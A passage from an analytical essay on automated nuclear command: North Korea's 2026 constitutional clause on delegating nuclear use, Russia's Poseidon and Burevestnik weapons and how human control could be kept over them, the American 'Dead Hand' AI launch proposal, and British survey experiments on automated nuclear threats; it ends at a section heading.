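North Korea wrote its policy on nuclear forces into its constitution in September 2023 (DW, *North Korea enshrines nuclear weapons in constitution*, 2023). The assembly amended the constitution again on 23 March 2026, but outsiders could not read the new text at first because the government had taken the constitution offline in March 2024. South Korea released a copy in early May 2026, and North Korea posted the text in November. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) and *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) both report that the posted text matched earlier accounts.

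Article 89 gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, which is another translation of Kim's title. In the Institute for the Study of War's translation, he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organisation. Sputnik's *朝鲜首次公布新宪法，承认存在朝韩两个国家* (2026), based on the text that North Korea posted, also describes delegation as optional. The Korea Times (2026) had reported the clause accurately on 6 May.

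Three days later a different story spread. *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the constitution now required retaliation if an assassin killed Kim. The News International's *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* quoted the automatic clause as a "revised Article 3" of the nuclear policy law, though the wording was essentially the same as in 2022. The constitution's own Article 3 is about citizenship, according to the translation in *Constitution of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (2026)* (Pyongyang Examiner, 2026).

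Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* traces the story to a South Korean newspaper's account of an intelligence briefing to parliament. Despite the headline, the article's summary of Article 89 mentions only a power to delegate. Article 89 contains no duty to strike and doesn't refer to Kim's death. The 2022 law's clause on automatic strikes depends on danger to the command system, which could arise while Kim is alive.

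The story was easier to believe that spring because American and Israeli forces had recently killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The historian Andrei Lankov told The News International that "Iran was the wake-up call". The war may have influenced Article 89, although the assembly met only weeks after the war began. It can't explain the automatic clause, which was already more than three years old.

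Specialists who read the constitution correctly still disagree about what it changed. 38 North's *Quick Take* considers it highly probable that practice stayed the same, arguing that plans to delegate launch authority had probably existed for years and citing the 2022 law as evidence. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, treats Article 89 as North Korea's first mention of nuclear delegation and a step towards decentralised command. At one point it writes that Kim "should" delegate, which is stronger than the "may" in its own translation.

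The institute has the better argument about the wording. The 2022 law describes a strike under a fixed plan, and 38 North's earlier analysis found no transfer of launch authority in it. But the new wording is poor evidence that practice has changed, since a government can publish an arrangement it has had for years. The institute also says Kim's willingness to delegate is unclear, so 38 North is probably right about practice.

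Article 89 does not limit delegation to threats to the state's survival. 38 North describes it as a power to delegate a counterstrike in a crisis, but the translated clause mentions neither a counterstrike nor a crisis, so Kim could delegate in peacetime and for a first strike. But officials with delegated authority could decide not to fire if they suspected a false alarm, an option the "automatic" model does not provide. It is unclear what would happen if they held back when the 2022 law required a strike.

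### Kill Chain and deliberate vagueness

South Korea's Kill Chain is a plan for pre-emptive strikes on North Korean missiles, and possibly on senior leaders, if a North Korean attack appears imminent. Smith dates it to about a decade before the 2022 law. Yoon Suk-yeol, who became South Korea's president in May 2022, put new emphasis on it, and Kim named it in his speech on the law. Kim also had reason to worry about the United States, because the Trump administration had in 2017 reviewed plans for a decapitation strike, according to the journalist Bob Woodward.

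The Institute for the Study of War considers fear of such a strike a likely reason for delegation, along with North Korea's effort to spread its weapons across more mobile launchers. Launchers hidden in remote areas are harder to destroy, but they may lose contact with headquarters and be unable to join a response.

Kurata warns against giving Kill Chain too much weight. Kim had included tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in a five-year plan in January 2021, well before Yoon took office, so North Korea would have passed a law on their use anyway. Kurata's argument is convincing for the law as a whole but less so for the automatic clause, which was a response to the specific threat of a decapitation strike and had no counterpart in the 2013 law.

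The two countries' plans could also trigger each other. If North Korea moved its launchers out of their shelters because it feared a strike, South Korean officers could read this as preparation for an attack, which is the condition for Kill Chain, and arm their aircraft. North Korea could then judge that an attack on its leadership was imminent, one of the conditions in Article 6, even though neither side had planned to attack.

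If South Korea did strike, attacking only the leadership would be very dangerous under the automatic clause, because it could trigger the launch that Kill Chain is meant to prevent. Planners would have to avoid hitting Kim's command posts or try to destroy nearly all the North's missiles at once. Han estimates that the North has roughly 60 to 100 nuclear weapons, so trying to destroy the missiles would require a much larger first strike, which could still fail if even a few survived.

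Vague wording helps North Korea, as secrecy protected Perimeter, because an enemy who knew the exact trigger could avoid setting it off. In *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*, a Reuters report carried by Lincoln Daily News, the analyst Chad O'Carroll suggests that the conditions may be deliberately vague to give military planners pause. CSIS notes that listing any conditions still makes North Korea's intentions somewhat clearer than before.

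The officers who would carry out the strike need more exact instructions than the published law gives. If their operation plan is as vague as the law, they will have to decide during an attack what counts as danger. If the plan is precise, the actual limit on automatic strikes is in a secret document that Kim can rewrite. The published law would not stop him because, as Davenport points out, the assembly that passed it is largely symbolic.

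## Poseidon and other uncrewed nuclear weapons

Russia is testing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Poseidon has no known automatic trigger of the kind in North Korea's law. People would decide whether to launch either weapon, but the weapon could have autonomy over where it goes and when it explodes. Poseidon would travel for days without a crew, so its warhead could explode long after the launch order, when the war had changed or ended. Burevestnik could fly for many hours.

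### Two weapons in testing

According to the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), Poseidon's main task is to carry a powerful nuclear warhead to an enemy's coast. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) describes Poseidon as a second-strike weapon, meant for use after the first exchange of warheads, and reports a range of 10,000 kilometres and a maximum depth of 1,000 metres. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026), drawing on the Russian newspaper Izvestia, puts the top speed at 60 to 70 knots, or 110 to 130 kilometres an hour. At that speed, a 10,000-kilometre trip would take three to four days. All these figures are uncertain, and even the reported length varies from about 20 to 24 metres.

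Putin claimed in October 2025 that Russia had successfully tested Poseidon. He said a submarine launched it and its reactor then started and ran for "a certain period of time". The US Defense Intelligence Agency also says that Russia tested both weapons that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026). But running a reactor for a while is much easier than crossing an ocean, and Putin's description gives no evidence that Poseidon can navigate or receive orders over its full range.

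Kristensen, Korda and colleagues did not believe Poseidon was operational in March 2026 (*Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, 2026). On 26 July Putin said it was in its final stage and heading for combat duty, according to the state broadcaster's site Vesti (2026). The navy has one submarine that can carry it, the *Belgorod*. A second, the *Khabarovsk*, began sea trials on 17 August, six years after the navy had planned to have it in service. The experts in Izvestia's article expect the first patrols by 2030.

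Burevestnik has a worse record. Kristensen and colleagues count nearly a dozen failed tests, including one that left a missile in the sea. Five scientists and two soldiers were killed in the attempt to recover it. Russia says Burevestnik flew 14,000 kilometres in October 2025, which would take more than 15 hours at a typical cruise-missile speed of 900 kilometres an hour. The online reference page *Nuclear Arsenal of Russia* says nobody has independently verified the flight and forecasts no deployment before 2027.

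Satellite images show a probable launch site next to a nuclear warhead store north of Moscow. By March 2026 builders had finished four of its nine suspected launcher garages. That August, both Russian aircraft that record missile-test data were on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya, according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026). Nilsen reported ships gathering there too. It is unclear whether a test followed.

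### Why an order to deploy is not an order to detonate

A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then coasts to targets set before launch. Nobody can recall it, so an order to launch is in practice an order to detonate. Slower weapons leave more time between launch and detonation.

| Weapon | Time to target | Contact on the way | Last known chance to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
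| Intercontinental ballistic missile | About 30 minutes | None that could stop it | Launch |
| Crewed bomber | Hours | Radio, in both directions | When the crew releases a bomb or missile |
| Burevestnik | About 15 hours for 14,000 km | Possible by radio or satellite; details unknown | Launch |
| Poseidon | Three to four days for 10,000 km at its reported top speed | Difficult while it is deep | Release from the submarine |

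Suppose Russian leaders release a Poseidon on Monday, after nuclear explosions on Russian soil, and agree to a ceasefire on Tuesday. The weapon reaches an American harbour on Thursday. The threat to the state's survival existed when the leaders gave the order, but it may be over when the warhead explodes. If the weapon is to strike only while such a threat exists, a person or a machine has to check again when the weapon nears the target. If people can't communicate with the weapon at that point, only its own software could check.

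The known safeguards apply when the order is given. According to Kristensen and colleagues, an order from Putin to use nuclear weapons needs a second signature from either the defence minister or the chief of the General Staff. No public account describes a similar step between a Poseidon's launch and its detonation.

The weapon may also have to make choices on the way. If it detected a minefield or a hostile submarine, it might change course or slow down, which would change when it arrived. Dmitry Boltenkov, one of Izvestia's experts, says that Poseidon could attack groups of warships as well as coasts. Unlike a city, a fleet can move thousands of kilometres in four days, so the weapon would have to find the ships and tell them from merchant vessels or a neutral navy. Whether it detonated would depend on what it found.

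Boltenkov also says that Poseidon could stay on duty at a fixed spot in the ocean and start its mission when it received a signal. The signal would then be the real launch order, provided that a person had to send it, because the order to deploy Poseidon would not yet be an order to attack. Lost contact helps to trigger Perimeter. There is no public evidence that it could also start a Poseidon's mission, but outsiders know too little about Poseidon's software to rule that out.

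Official promises of human control are hard to interpret. Su and colleagues find broad agreement that people should control nuclear decisions, but states have not clearly defined which actions that control must cover. A government could say it had kept human control of a Poseidon because a person released it, even if nobody could influence the weapon afterwards.

Uncrewed nuclear weapons are usually contrasted with crewed bombers. Under a Cold War American procedure, bombers could take off on warning and fly to a set point outside enemy territory, where they turned back unless they received a further order. The crew could also ask for an order to be repeated, or report that something looked wrong.

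Even with bombers, an attack can be recalled only until the crew fires a missile. Russian bombers depend mainly on cruise missiles, and a new model reportedly has a range of more than 6,500 kilometres, so the last chance to stop an attack could come several hours before the explosion. Bombers are also easier to destroy than a weapon hidden in the deep sea. On 1 June 2025, Ukrainian drones destroyed seven of Russia's Tu-95 bombers at their bases.

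### Radio under water

Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves. A signal falls to about 37% of its strength over a distance of roughly

503 / √(*σ* × *f*) metres

where *σ* is the conductivity of the water, about 4 siemens per metre in the sea, and *f* is the frequency in hertz. Navies commonly send messages to submarines at around 20,000 hertz, where this distance is 1.8 metres. The submarine has to come near the surface or float an antenna there. At 80 hertz the distance is 28 metres, and a signal from a powerful transmitter can reach a submarine more than a hundred metres down. But at 1,000 metres, even that signal would be weaker by a factor of more than a thousand trillion.

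Such low frequencies also carry very little information, and a short code can take minutes to arrive. The transmitters need antennas tens of kilometres long, which are easy targets in a nuclear war. These antennas are also far too big for a torpedo, so a Poseidon that received a recall order this way could not confirm it on the same channel. If the senders heard nothing, they would not know whether it had stopped, missed the message or already sunk.

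Sound travels much further under water, but it would take almost two hours to cover 10,000 kilometres, and an enemy could try to drown out the signal. Poseidon could also rise at set times to listen for radio messages, but it would then lose some of the depth and speed that are supposed to protect it.

Burevestnik should be easier to contact than Poseidon because it flies. But it would fly low and soon pass beyond a ground station's horizon, so it would need satellites or relay aircraft, which might not survive a nuclear war. A weapon in orbit is easy to reach by radio, but it can still fail. American officials say that Russia is developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. In April 2025, a Russian satellite that observers link to the project appeared to be spinning out of control. A similar fault in an armed satellite could leave nobody able to command its nuclear warhead.

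### Possible limits and their costs

A government could allow the release of a Poseidon only after a nuclear war had begun. The delay would matter little, because a weapon that takes days to arrive can't stop an incoming attack. But the submarine carrying it would have to survive until then. The *Belgorod* and the *Khabarovsk* can reportedly carry six Poseidons each, so an enemy who sank one submarine before release could destroy six weapons at once. Leaving Poseidons on the seabed in peacetime would spread that risk, but it would mean releasing them before a war had begun. They could also malfunction there, or another country could find them.

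Fixed routes and target areas would limit the weapon's autonomy over where it travels and strikes. Designers could make it arm only inside a set area and strike only targets that its operators chose before release. But an enemy who learned the route could fill it with sensors and mines. The weapon would also be much less useful against moving ships.

The limit would be only as reliable as the weapon's navigation. Satellite positioning signals don't reach a submerged torpedo, so it would have to estimate its position from its own movements and perhaps compare the sea floor with a stored map. If its estimate drifted by two kilometres a day, it would be eight kilometres off after four days. Kristensen and colleagues cite rumours that the warhead may have a yield of several megatons, in which case that error would hardly save the target city. But near a border, it could bring the explosion closer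 to a country that was not in the war. Larger errors are possible, and the weapon's estimated position could be inside the permitted area when the weapon was outside it.

Requiring the weapon to receive a signal before it arms would do the most to restore a human decision. Leaders could wait until the weapon was near its target before deciding whether they still wanted to use it. Without the signal, it would not explode. But as with the coded locks on American weapons, retaliation would fail if nobody was left to send the signal. An enemy could also try to jam it.

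Russia could use another system to send the signal. Its rocket forces have a regiment of Sirena-M missiles, which Kristensen and colleagues believe are command missiles like Perimeter's. The signal from such a missile would have trouble reaching a Poseidon deep under water. If sensors rather than people could launch the missile, no person would have made the later decision either.

The opposite design would let the weapon continue unless it received a stop order. Jamming could then keep the retaliation from being cancelled, but a single missed message could cause an explosion after a ceasefire. Bombers that turned back unless they received a further order risked failing to retaliate rather than attacking by mistake. A government that fears decapitation has a reason to choose a weapon that continues by default.

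A timer could disable the warhead without any contact with the weapon. A Poseidon on a four-day trip could permanently disable its warhead after about six days, so that a ceasefire would not leave an armed weapon at sea for months. The two spare days would have to cover any detours, and an enemy who could delay the weapon for longer than that would cause the warhead to be disabled before it arrived. If Russia wanted the weapon to wait on the seabed for half a year, the timer would have to run for at least that long, and would give little protection if the war ended in the first week. Disabling the warhead would also leave a reactor and nuclear material in the sea, where another country might recover them.

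A timer and an arming signal work best together. The weapon would stay unarmed unless it received a new human order, and once the timer ran out, it could no longer act on one. This combination comes closest to the bomber rule, but it also makes retaliation least certain.

### The missile-defence argument

Russia justifies both weapons by arguing that American missile defences could one day stop its retaliation. The United States is developing a system called Golden Dome. Igor Korotchenko, the editor of a Russian defence magazine, told Vesti that it is meant above all to intercept weapons in near-Earth orbit, so Russia is testing something that flies low and is hard to detect. Poseidon would avoid such defences by travelling underwater. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) also describes the two weapons as ways around missile defences. Kristensen and colleagues accept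 that Russian leaders have long held this fear, but also list national prestige and the wish to keep up with the United States among the motives for Russia's wider nuclear modernisation.

Missile defence alone is a weak reason to build these weapons. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 1,600 warheads on deployed land- and sea-based missiles. A defence that stopped 90% of them would still let about 160 through, and no defence has been shown to come close to that rate against an attack of that size. The argument is stronger if the United States strikes first. If that strike destroyed 90% of the warheads and the defence stopped 90% of the rest, only about 16 would get through. Sixteen nuclear explosions would be a catastrophe for any country, but a Russian planner might not want to rely on so few.

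Critics doubt that the new weapons would add much. In *Signal and Substance*, the private consultancy Grey Dynamics judges both to be years from credible service. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, which is not a neutral source, cites Western analysts who consider Burevestnik detectable, a radiation hazard and more propaganda than capability. It also notes that the United States abandoned a similar missile, Project Pluto, in 1964 because of the safety and environmental risks. In *Busting the Burevestnik*, a podcast about the missile's probable launch site, Lewis and Eveleth (2024) discuss whether bureaucratic politics is driving the project.

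The American military takes the weapons more seriously. General Gregory Guillot, who heads the command that defends North America, testified in 2025 that "if fielded" they would severely challenge its ability to detect an attack, identify it and choose a response. Kristensen and colleagues caution that the US military tends to favour worst-case estimates, but Guillot's concern is reasonable for Poseidon. An unexplained explosion in a harbour several days into a ceasefire could look like a new attack, and American leaders would have to decide whether Russia had broken the ceasefire or had been unable to stop a weapon it released before the ceasefire began.

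The critics are probably right about the next few years, given the test record. If the weapons eventually work, they could make retaliation somewhat more certain by getting past defences, but this doesn't require giving up control after release. Surviving leaders would have days to send a Poseidon an arming signal. Only a plan for the case where nobody survives to send that signal would need a weapon that can finish the attack alone.

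## Automated nuclear threats: an American proposal and a survey experiment

Russia's new weapons also prompted an American proposal to automate the launch decision. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that Poseidon, stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons could leave a president too little time to respond to an attack. They suggested that the United States might need an AI system to respond instead. The system would be meant to deter attacks on the United States, but a state might also use such a system to support an invasion. In a survey experiment reported in *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) found some evidence that a nuclear threat works better when a computer would carry it out.

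### Shrinking warning time

Lowther and McGiffin call the loss of warning time "attack-time compression". Missiles had already cut warning from hours in the age of bombers to 30 minutes or less. A RAND engineer they quote thought a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes. Lowther and McGiffin also worry about low-flying cruise missiles, which radar can miss. An enemy could use a few to destroy command posts and radio links before the main attack.

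O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, answers the proposal weapon by weapon. A hypersonic glide vehicle launches on a ballistic missile, then manoeuvres through the atmosphere to its target. Over long distances it is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so the president would have more time. Officers might not know where the gliders would land, but they would probably know how many were coming. Poseidon could destroy a port, but it could not reach Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. O'Brien concedes that cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a problem, but notes that they have been one for decades.

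The reply is convincing on glide vehicles and Poseidon but weaker on cruise missiles, because a danger can be old and still unsolved. An automatic system would not solve it either. Lowther and McGiffin's system would respond when sensors detected incoming weapons, so it could not respond to missiles the sensors missed. Better software might find some of those missiles, but the president could use that extra warning too.

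In an interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Field 2019, *Strangelove redux*), Horowitz objected more broadly that a country whose weapons can survive a first strike can tolerate some loss of warning time, because it can always retaliate later. Lowther and McGiffin dislike relying on this because it means accepting a first strike and the deaths of many Americans. But an automatic launch would not stop missiles already on their way. It could destroy weapons the enemy had not yet fired, and it might deter the attack. American submarines at sea already provide much of that deterrence.

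### The other options

Lowther and McGiffin considered three alternatives to automation. The first was to make US forces better able to survive an attack, for instance by putting missiles on trucks and trains instead of in silos. That would mean radically changing a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years, and an attack could still kill the country's leaders. The second was to strike first when intelligence showed that an enemy was preparing to attack, a policy they call "antithetical to American values". The third was to place missiles near adversaries' borders, so that those countries also had little warning and might agree to arms control. They think the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles came about this way, but the approach could fail if one country, such as China, refused to take part.

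Lowther and McGiffin did not formally choose among the four options, and wrote that the choice was not their primary concern. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019), Lowther complained that critics had ignored this, though he admitted that their title was meant to provoke. Field thought they clearly favoured AI. Their next article, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), supports that reading, since it no longer presents automation as one option among four.

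O'Brien listed cheaper measures, including mobile command posts, backup communications and letters of last resort for American submarines. The next presidential aircraft could have mid-air refuelling, giving a president extra hours in relative safety. These measures address the risk that leaders are killed or rushed, without requiring a machine to recognise an attack. A submarine captain with a letter could also wait out a false alarm.

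### Decisions made in advance

In the 2024 article's more detailed description of the system, a newly elected president would meet advisers, work through possible first strikes on the United States and choose a response to each. Staff would enter these choices into the system, which would have two modes. In manual mode, software would process the warning data faster than the current system does and show the president the preselected response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, the system would detect the incoming weapons, find the closest scenario and authorise the response itself.

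Lowther calls this changing the order from "detect-decide-direct" to "decide-detect-direct". The change is meant to address a real weakness. Military staff regularly rehearse nuclear attacks but, according to Lowther and McGiffin, presidents do not take part, so a president would first face the decision during an actual attack. Having presidents rehearse would help even if the United States never built an automatic mode.

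They argue that their design does not give AI the authority to decide, because the president has already decided. But the software would have to judge which planned scenario was closest to the actual attack. Suppose the president had planned for one missile from North Korea and for 300 from Russia, and the sensors then reported 20 from somewhere in the Pacific. The president would have made no decision about that attack. The software would use a programmer's measure of similarity to choose between firing a few weapons at one country and hundreds at another. It would then have autonomy over both whether and where to strike.

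Manual mode has a milder version of this problem. Field describes a study in which pilots said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In simulations they trusted it anyway, and afterwards they told the researchers, wrongly, that there had been other evidence. A president shown a past decision labelled as the best match might be even less inclined to question it.

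Lowther and McGiffin oppose using general AI, meaning a system with broad abilities, and would use only narrow programs for tasks such as recognising the heat of a missile launch. Several algorithms of different designs would perform each task, and all of them would have to agree before the data was passed on. If they disagreed, a person would step in. Lowther points out that people make mistakes too, and that the United States has avoided nuclear disaster through layers of protection rather than perfect individuals.

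As with past false alarms, different algorithms can still share a cause of error, such as a faulty sensor or the same simulated training data. The human fallback could also undermine the system's purpose of saving time, because an attacker who confused one algorithm would force the system back to the slow procedure. If the designers let the system ignore disagreements between algorithms, they would lose the protection the fallback provides.

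Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, asked how errors would build up across a larger system. They identified 99 American nuclear command systems from public sources and, after interviewing specialists, judged that about 39% could plausibly use deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. If the same share held across the whole network, 93 or more systems could use it. If each of 93 systems erred in one case in 1,000, and the errors were independent, at least one system would err in about 9% of cases. Most of these errors would be harmless, but testers would have to find the harmful combinations.

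O'Brien doubted that a machine could cope with the data available in a war. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned Go, a complex game in which both players can see every stone. In a nuclear crisis, an enemy would send false signals and attack the satellites and communications on which the system relied. Lowther replied that AI's limitations in 2019 would not necessarily last one, five or ten years. He was right about the pace of progress, and Schwartz and Horowitz wrote in August 2026 that recent advances made it easy to believe that automated launch was technically possible. But even a better model could not recover the data lost when a satellite was destroyed.

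### The proposed trigger

Lowther and McGiffin's proposal does not limit automatic launches to threats to the country's survival. They suggest that in a crisis the president could switch the system to automatic mode and tell the adversary that it would respond to "any strike against the United States", so one missile aimed at a remote base would be enough to trigger a launch. Field notes that, unlike Perimeter, the system would not have to wait for a nuclear explosion, so a false alarm that passed its checks could start a war.

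A president could limit automatic launch to the most extreme cases by choosing "do nothing yet" as the response to every attack below a certain size. But the president could change that setting at any time and, as with Perimeter's trigger conditions, would have a reason to keep it secret.

Telling the adversary about automatic mode might make the adversary more cautious, but it might also look like preparation for war. Soviet officials rejected such a disclosure for Perimeter. Lowther and McGiffin do not explain how a president could stop a response after the system had authorised it, although the president could presumably return to manual mode beforehand.

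The proposal has little support, even among people who want more AI in nuclear command. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*, the speaker who argued for using AI across almost the whole system excluded letting it release nuclear weapons without human supervision. O'Brien also wanted AI to help analysts. In 1962 American intelligence had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a base known to store nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis ended. Software that made the connection in time could have warned American leaders who were planning to invade Cuba, and it would not have needed the power to launch weapons.

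### Why giving up a choice can make a threat believable

The economist Thomas Schelling developed the theory behind automated threats. In *The Art of Commitment* (1966), he observed that governments sometimes make a threat sincerely and then change their minds when it is time to act. An adversary who expects this can ignore the threat. He wrote that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, but that some French people doubted the same troops would defend France.

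A government can deal with such doubts by making it hard for itself to back out. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled arriving as a graduate student at the idea that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". American troops in Cold War Europe were an example. The Soviet Union would have had to kill thousands of them to invade, and the United States could hardly have stayed out of the war after that. The university lecture notes *credible commitments* call the resulting defence "nearly automatic".

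Leaders have also claimed that a launch would be automatic when it was not. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev warned that if the West sent tanks, "Our rockets will fly automatically" (quoted in Schelling's book, in a passage reproduced on the website Athenarium). Perimeter did not enter service until 26 years later.

The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. This works only if the other driver sees it in time, and it is fatal if both drivers do it.

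Schelling also described a threat that "leaves something to chance". In his example, two climbers are tied together on a cliff. Neither would jump, because both would die, but one can move closer to the edge until the other gives in for fear of a slip. A nuclear-armed state can similarly raise the risk of a war that it would never choose to start.

A small model shows what such a threat has to achieve. Let *p* be the chance of a nuclear attack, as the threatened country sees it, if it crosses the line. Let *q* be the chance if it stays behind the line, *H* the harm that an attack would do, and *C* the cost of giving in. Crossing the line has an expected cost of *p* × *H*, and staying behind it has an expected cost of *q* × *H* + *C*. The country does better to give in when

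(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C*

Automation strengthens the threat if it raises *p*. But a machine that might also fire by mistake raises *q*, which weakens the threat because a country gains less by giving in if it may be attacked anyway.

Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation commits a leader to a threat more firmly than older methods do. When leaders make public threats, put weapons on high alert or delegate launch authority to officers, a person still has to decide to fire. They quote the political scientist Dan Reiter: "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". Firmer commitment may not help a state to coerce others, however. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear threats work for anything except self-defence. In the Kargil War of 1999, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, apparently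 hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, but India fought back.

### Three experiments in Britain

No government is known to have used an automated nuclear threat to coerce another, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with surveys. They publicly registered their hypotheses before each survey, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

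In one version, Putin would decide whether to carry out the threat. In the other, Russian AI would launch a nuclear weapon automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and the automated version also said that the system was switched on.

The first study also told participants whether Putin or the computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this information from the later studies because a real system might well include an override and such a stark contrast could have exaggerated the effect.

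| | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 UK citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 UK citizens, February 2024 | 117 Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Statement about who makes the final decision | Included | Removed | Removed |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Significantly higher with automation | 39.1% with automation, 38.5% without; no significant difference |
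| Support for crossing the line | Significantly lower with automation | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower with automation; significant |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher with automation | Significantly higher with automation | 28.2% with automation, 26.3% without; no significant difference |

In the first study, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other version. Still, between 42% and 47% of each group supported using missiles or aircraft to help Estonia. The authors attribute this to Britain's duty to defend a NATO ally and to some people's belief that Russia was bluffing.

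The second study again found that the public considered automated threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz's August 2026 article reports an effect of more than 13 points in a sample of over 1,000 people, apparently from this study. But the difference in support for crossing the line was no longer statistically significant.

MPs showed the reverse pattern. They were less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated, although they did not think Russia was any more likely to carry it out. This fits poorly with the theory that automation works by making a threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, and chose to avoid the worst outcome. Or the MPs may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. Both explanations are plausible,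 but the study tested neither, and a nine-point change in a group of 117 is only about ten people.

An explicit nuclear threat from Putin affected the MPs more than the automation of that threat did. The 2025 preprint by Schwartz and Horowitz reports that participants first read a vaguer warning, which did not mention nuclear use. The MPs put the chance of a nuclear attack at 34.3% after that warning and at 38.5% after the explicit threat that left the decision to Putin. Automation added almost nothing to that estimate. The explicit threat reduced their willingness to cross the line by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automation reduced it by a further 0.18.

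The public's fear of accidents complicates the first study's result. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that this fear could help a state that makes threats, because threats are meant to make the other side feel that nuclear war is possible. In the model above, this works only if giving in removes the danger, for instance because Russia would then switch the system off. But participants thought that an accidental launch was over 13 points more likely even if NATO stayed behind the line. This increase in *q* is about as large as the 12.3-point increase in *p*, so the benefit of giving in should hardly have changed, yet participants became more opposed to crossing the line. They may have reacted to the overall level of danger, or assumed that it would pass once Russia had what it wanted.

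Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automated threats to work against Russia by making the British public see it as more dangerous and want to spend more on defence. The first study found no significant difference in either. Fear of Russia was already high after any explicit nuclear threat, so the survey had little room to detect an increase.

### What the surveys leave open

The scenario told participants that the system existed and was running, whereas a real government would have to work that out. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a state would be unlikely to share its source code, since an enemy could search it for weaknesses. It would also have a reason to bluff, because a pretended system could frighten others without the risk of an accident. Leaders also tend to guard their control over important decisions, so a claim to have given it up may sound false. The effects in the surveys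 are therefore probably larger than an announcement alone would produce. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a threat can work without being certain, and that a claim from an autocrat who distrusts the army or is losing a war might be easier to believe.

The experiments covered one country, one crisis and one threatening state. A Russian leader was a natural choice, but Russia's history of nuclear threats and experience with Perimeter may have made automation easier to imagine than it would be elsewhere. Answering a survey also differs from deciding in a crisis, when ministers would have secret intelligence and time to consult allies and send messages to Moscow. Most MPs would have no part in the decision, so their answers are better evidence of the political pressure on a prime minister than of what the prime minister would do.

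The surveys also cannot show whether Putin, or any other leader, would turn such a system on. A leader who did so would have to accept the risk of an accident, and the surveys do not measure how leaders weigh that risk against a modest gain in bargaining power.

### From survival to coercion

The trigger in the experiments was conventional military aid to an ally. NATO aircraft over Estonia would not threaten the survival of the Russian state, and Russia could end the danger to its troops by withdrawing them. Yet the system in the scenario has sensors, a rule and a connection to the weapons, the same basic parts as a system built to respond to threats to a state's survival. An operator who wanted to use a defensive system for coercion might need to change only the rule, and an outsider watching the radars and missile bases would not see the change.

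A government could also stretch the meaning of a survival limit without changing its wording. It could annex land it had occupied, as Russia claimed to do with four Ukrainian regions in 2022, and then describe any attempt to retake it as an attack on its own territory. The wording on territorial integrity in Russia's 2024 doctrine already allows this interpretation.

Schelling's argument also suggests that automation adds least to a threat's credibility when survival is at stake, because few people doubt that a nuclear-armed state would retaliate if an enemy were destroying it. They may doubt its ability to retaliate if its leaders were dead, and a system like Perimeter addresses that problem. People doubt a state's willingness to retaliate when the stakes are smaller, such as a strip of conquered territory, so a leader gains most from seeming to have no choice in those cases. A state that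 had built an automatic system for the extreme case would therefore be tempted to extend it to cases where its threats were harder to believe.

Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use. They advise other nuclear-armed states to make sure their weapons could survive a first strike, which would reduce the pressure to build such systems in self-defence. They also advise NATO to rehearse its response to an automated threat in war games. However, survivable weapons would not remove the temptation to coerce. In the scenario, Russia has a large arsenal and still automates its threat to keep NATO out of Estonia.

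### Credibility and the override

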